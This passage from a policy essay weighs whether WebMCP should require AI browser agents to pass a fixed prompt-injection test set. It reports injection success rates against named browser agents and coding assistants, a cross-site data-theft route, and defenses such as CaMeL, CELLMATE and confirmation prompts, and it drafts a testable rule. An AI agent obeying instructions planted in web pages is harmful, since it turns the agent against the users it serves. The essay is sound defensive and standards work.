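Both sides of the argument can use these results. In late 2026 a product from a well-known company still failed a plain injection every time, and a basic test would have caught that failure. But Comet would have passed the same test and then failed most trials of the other attack. The sample is small, so a result of zero failures doesn't rule out occasional ones.

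Coding assistants may be vulnerable too. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) cites a study in which planted prompts succeeded 84% of the time against Copilot and Cursor, though newer versions may do better.

It isn't always clear what counts as failing. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven browsers with AI agents in January and February 2026. In one test, when the user asked the agent to do what the page instructed, ChatGPT Atlas in Agent Mode obeyed, while Claude for Chrome, Comet and Gemini in Chrome refused. Andrews found that three Claude models ignored instructions in headers by default but obeyed in 7 of 9 runs when the user told them to follow the site's directions. A user who says that may want what the site asks for, so the same page could serve as an attack or as a benign control. The custodian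 would have to decide how much authority the user had given the page.

### Exposure and repair

Buyers can't easily find out which products fail. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) reports that Perplexity had published research on resisting injections but had not documented how it evaluated Comet's safety or what the results were. Comet still resisted the plain injection in all 20 trials, so buyers could not have predicted its performance from the lack of published results. A shared test would expose careless developers and help careful ones show that their products resist known attacks.

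Developers respond inconsistently when outsiders report a weakness. Roesner and Kohlbrenner told all the browser makers about their findings more than 60 days before publication. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent thoughtful replies. OpenAI declined the report because it didn't include a complete injection attack, and the other three had not replied when the paper appeared. An agreed test item would at least define what counts as a failure.

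It is less clear whether a compulsory item would also speed up repairs. CISA's due dates for fixing exploited flaws are the nearest precedent, but the available figures don't isolate their effect. Browser makers greatly raised their combined Interop score in 2025 although nobody could compel them, so publishing every product's results might achieve much of what a requirement would. A requirement matters most for developers who would otherwise not take the test.

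### What could go wrong

Companies can treat a minimum as the target, as one antivirus company did with the WildList. An agent developer with two security engineers might have them stop looking for new attacks and work on passing the test instead. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI already run adaptive tests for their own reasons and have little cause to stop, and a developer that does no testing can only improve. The risk is greatest for companies with small testing budgets.

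A pass can also mislead buyers into relying on their agents more, which could cancel the benefit of the minimum. Suppose 80% of the attacks an agent meets are copies of known attacks and 20% are new, and that it falls for 10% of the copies and 30% of the new ones. Overall, 14% of attacks succeed. If the required minimum cuts failures on copies to 1%, the overall rate drops to 6.8%. But if each successful new attack does ten times as much damage as a successful copy, because its author is after money, total damage falls by only about 11%. If buyers then trust the certificate enough to give their agents 12% more of the same work, total damage returns to about its original level.

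A test would supply the definition of compliance that Di Maio found missing from the draft. But the wording of the certificate would matter, because a company could advertise its agent as "WebMCP secure" after it had resisted only 200 old attacks.

Training on the same attacks might also give competing products the same blind spots. Suppose five agents each fall for 10% of new attacks. About one new attack in 100,000 beats all five if their weaknesses are unrelated, but one in ten does if their weaknesses are identical. The average failure rate doesn't change, but identical weaknesses let a single text reach every product's users. Products already share some weaknesses without a shared set of attacks. The second attack in *Voluntary Servitude* worked at least some of the time on browser agents from four companies. No experiment has shown that a compulsory set would make this worse. A custodian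 could check by comparing how often products fail the same new attacks before and after their developers start training on the set. Requiring a result rather than a particular defense also leaves room for products that fail in different ways.

Small developers would bear a disproportionate share of the cost. Computing for 4,000 runs would cost only about $240 at AgentDojo's 2024 prices, but staff time would cost far more. Small developers may also rely on small models, which were the most likely to follow real injections, so exempting these developers would leave the most vulnerable users unprotected. It would be fairer to give small developers a free test service and let them pass by restricting what their agents can do. In Firefox's AI mode, for example, the agent receives the main page's text only when the user clicks a "Summarize page" button, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that it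 couldn't act on the page.

### Other rules a standards group could write

| Rule | What compliance shows | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attack set | The product resisted listed attacks when tested | Upkeep and repeated runs | New attacks |
| Adaptive testing | A particular attacker rarely succeeded within a budget | Skilled testers for each release | Better attackers |
| Restricted websites and actions | Forbidden requests fail, whatever a page tells the agent | Lost features, writing policies | Harm within the limits |
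| User confirmation | The user had a chance to refuse | Interruptions | Users who click without reading |
| Separating data from control | Untrusted text can't add actions | Fewer completed tasks | False information |
| Incident reports with regression tests | Known failures haven't returned | Logging and privacy work | Attacks nobody noticed |

Adaptive testing measures something more useful than a fixed set of attacks does, but its results depend on who attacks. PIGuard came out best in one team's adaptive tests and worst in another's, so a common pass mark would be hard to defend. A requirement to undergo adaptive testing and publish its budget and results would be more workable.

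Limits built into an agent's design can give firmer protection. Browsers already have a same-origin policy, which stops one website from reading another's content. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that four of the seven AI browsers could read material from other sites embedded in a page, and used this access to steal data through Atlas. A rule against such access is easy to test, but an agent that can't combine information from two websites is less useful.

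*CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) limits actions more precisely by checking the requests that the browser sends to a website instead of the agent's clicks. The website supplies a map of what each request does, so a policy might allow only purchases below $50. The system blocked WASP's injection attacks and added 7.25% to 15% to the time taken. It depends on websites to write accurate maps, and a model that chose policies for each task was right a little over 94% of the time. An attacker could also still persuade the agent to make a wrong purchase that the policy allows, such as the wrong toaster for $40.

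CaMeL separates data from control by writing the agent's program from the user's request alone, for example "get the library page, find the Saturday hours, show them." *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, describes this protection as deterministic. A visitor comment can't trigger a renewal because no step in the program renews anything, but it could still supply a false closing time. CaMeL also more than halved the share of tasks that GPT-4o-mini completed in the AutoDojo tests.

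Meng and colleagues argue that designs like CaMeL suit browser agents poorly, because a click at a given point on the screen may read an email or delete it. WebMCP could help, because it lets websites offer named tools with defined inputs, such as one for renewing loans. Chrome for Developers (2026) recommends that websites label tools whose output may contain untrusted text. A hostile site can still misdescribe its tools, so the browser would need its own check on any request that spends money.

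Confirmation boxes are simpler, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite years of research showing that people often miss warnings and tire of repeated requests for permission. The Frontier Model Forum similarly warns of an "illusion of oversight". If a group requires confirmation, it should do so only for a few serious actions, such as payments and deletions.

Incident reports would supply realistic attacks for a shared set, but users would miss most of them. Only 236 of the 15,387 injections in the web survey were plainly visible on the page. Agents would therefore need to log what they read and did, and somebody would need to protect those logs. Zhang and colleagues date each injection in BrowseSafe++ by when a live product detected it. Such dates would help a custodian decide when to retire an attack from the set.

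None of these rules replaces the others. If WebMCP could have only one, limits on serious actions would be the best choice, because they still work when an attacker changes the wording and ordinary tests can check them. An attack set is most useful for the actions those limits still allow.

### The WebMCP sentence as a testable rule

The proposal says only that implementers must protect against at least the attacks in the dataset. The following version is an illustration, and all of its numbers are debatable.

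1. **Scope:** The developer of an agent that uses WebMCP states the browser, agent, model and settings under test, and registers each test before it begins.
2. **Attacks:** An independent tester runs the 200 attacks in version 2027.1 of the set ten times each. Of these, 150 are public and 50 are secret.
3. **Threshold:** The 40 attacks that seek a payment, a deletion or personal data must never succeed. The other 160 may succeed in at most 1% of runs overall, at most 2% of runs of the secret ones, and at most three of the ten runs of any one attack.
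4. **Benign controls:** The tester runs a harmless version of each item ten times. The agent must complete at least 90% of these tasks and may refuse or abandon at most 5%. Asking for confirmation before a payment or deletion is not a refusal.
5. **Expiry:** The pass ends after six months, or as soon as the model, defenses or permissions change.
6. **Permitted claim:** The developer may say "Passed WebMCP attack set 2027.1, which tests known attacks only," with the date and the configuration tested. The developer may not describe the agent as secure on the strength of the result.

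If failures are independent, an agent that fails 0.5% of runs on the 160 less serious attacks would almost always meet the 1% limit, and one that fails 2% would almost never meet it. The rule for serious attacks is weaker than it looks, because an agent that fails one run in 1,000 would get through all 400 runs without a failure about two times in three. More runs would help, but less than a browser that enforces payment limits.

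An agent could also meet every condition and still be fooled by an attacker who revises a text a few dozen times. The secret items need a custodian that developers trust and money to pay for it, and WebMCP has neither. The expiry rule could also fail, because a small developer who rents a model from a larger company may not know when the model has changed, and may keep advertising a pass that has expired.
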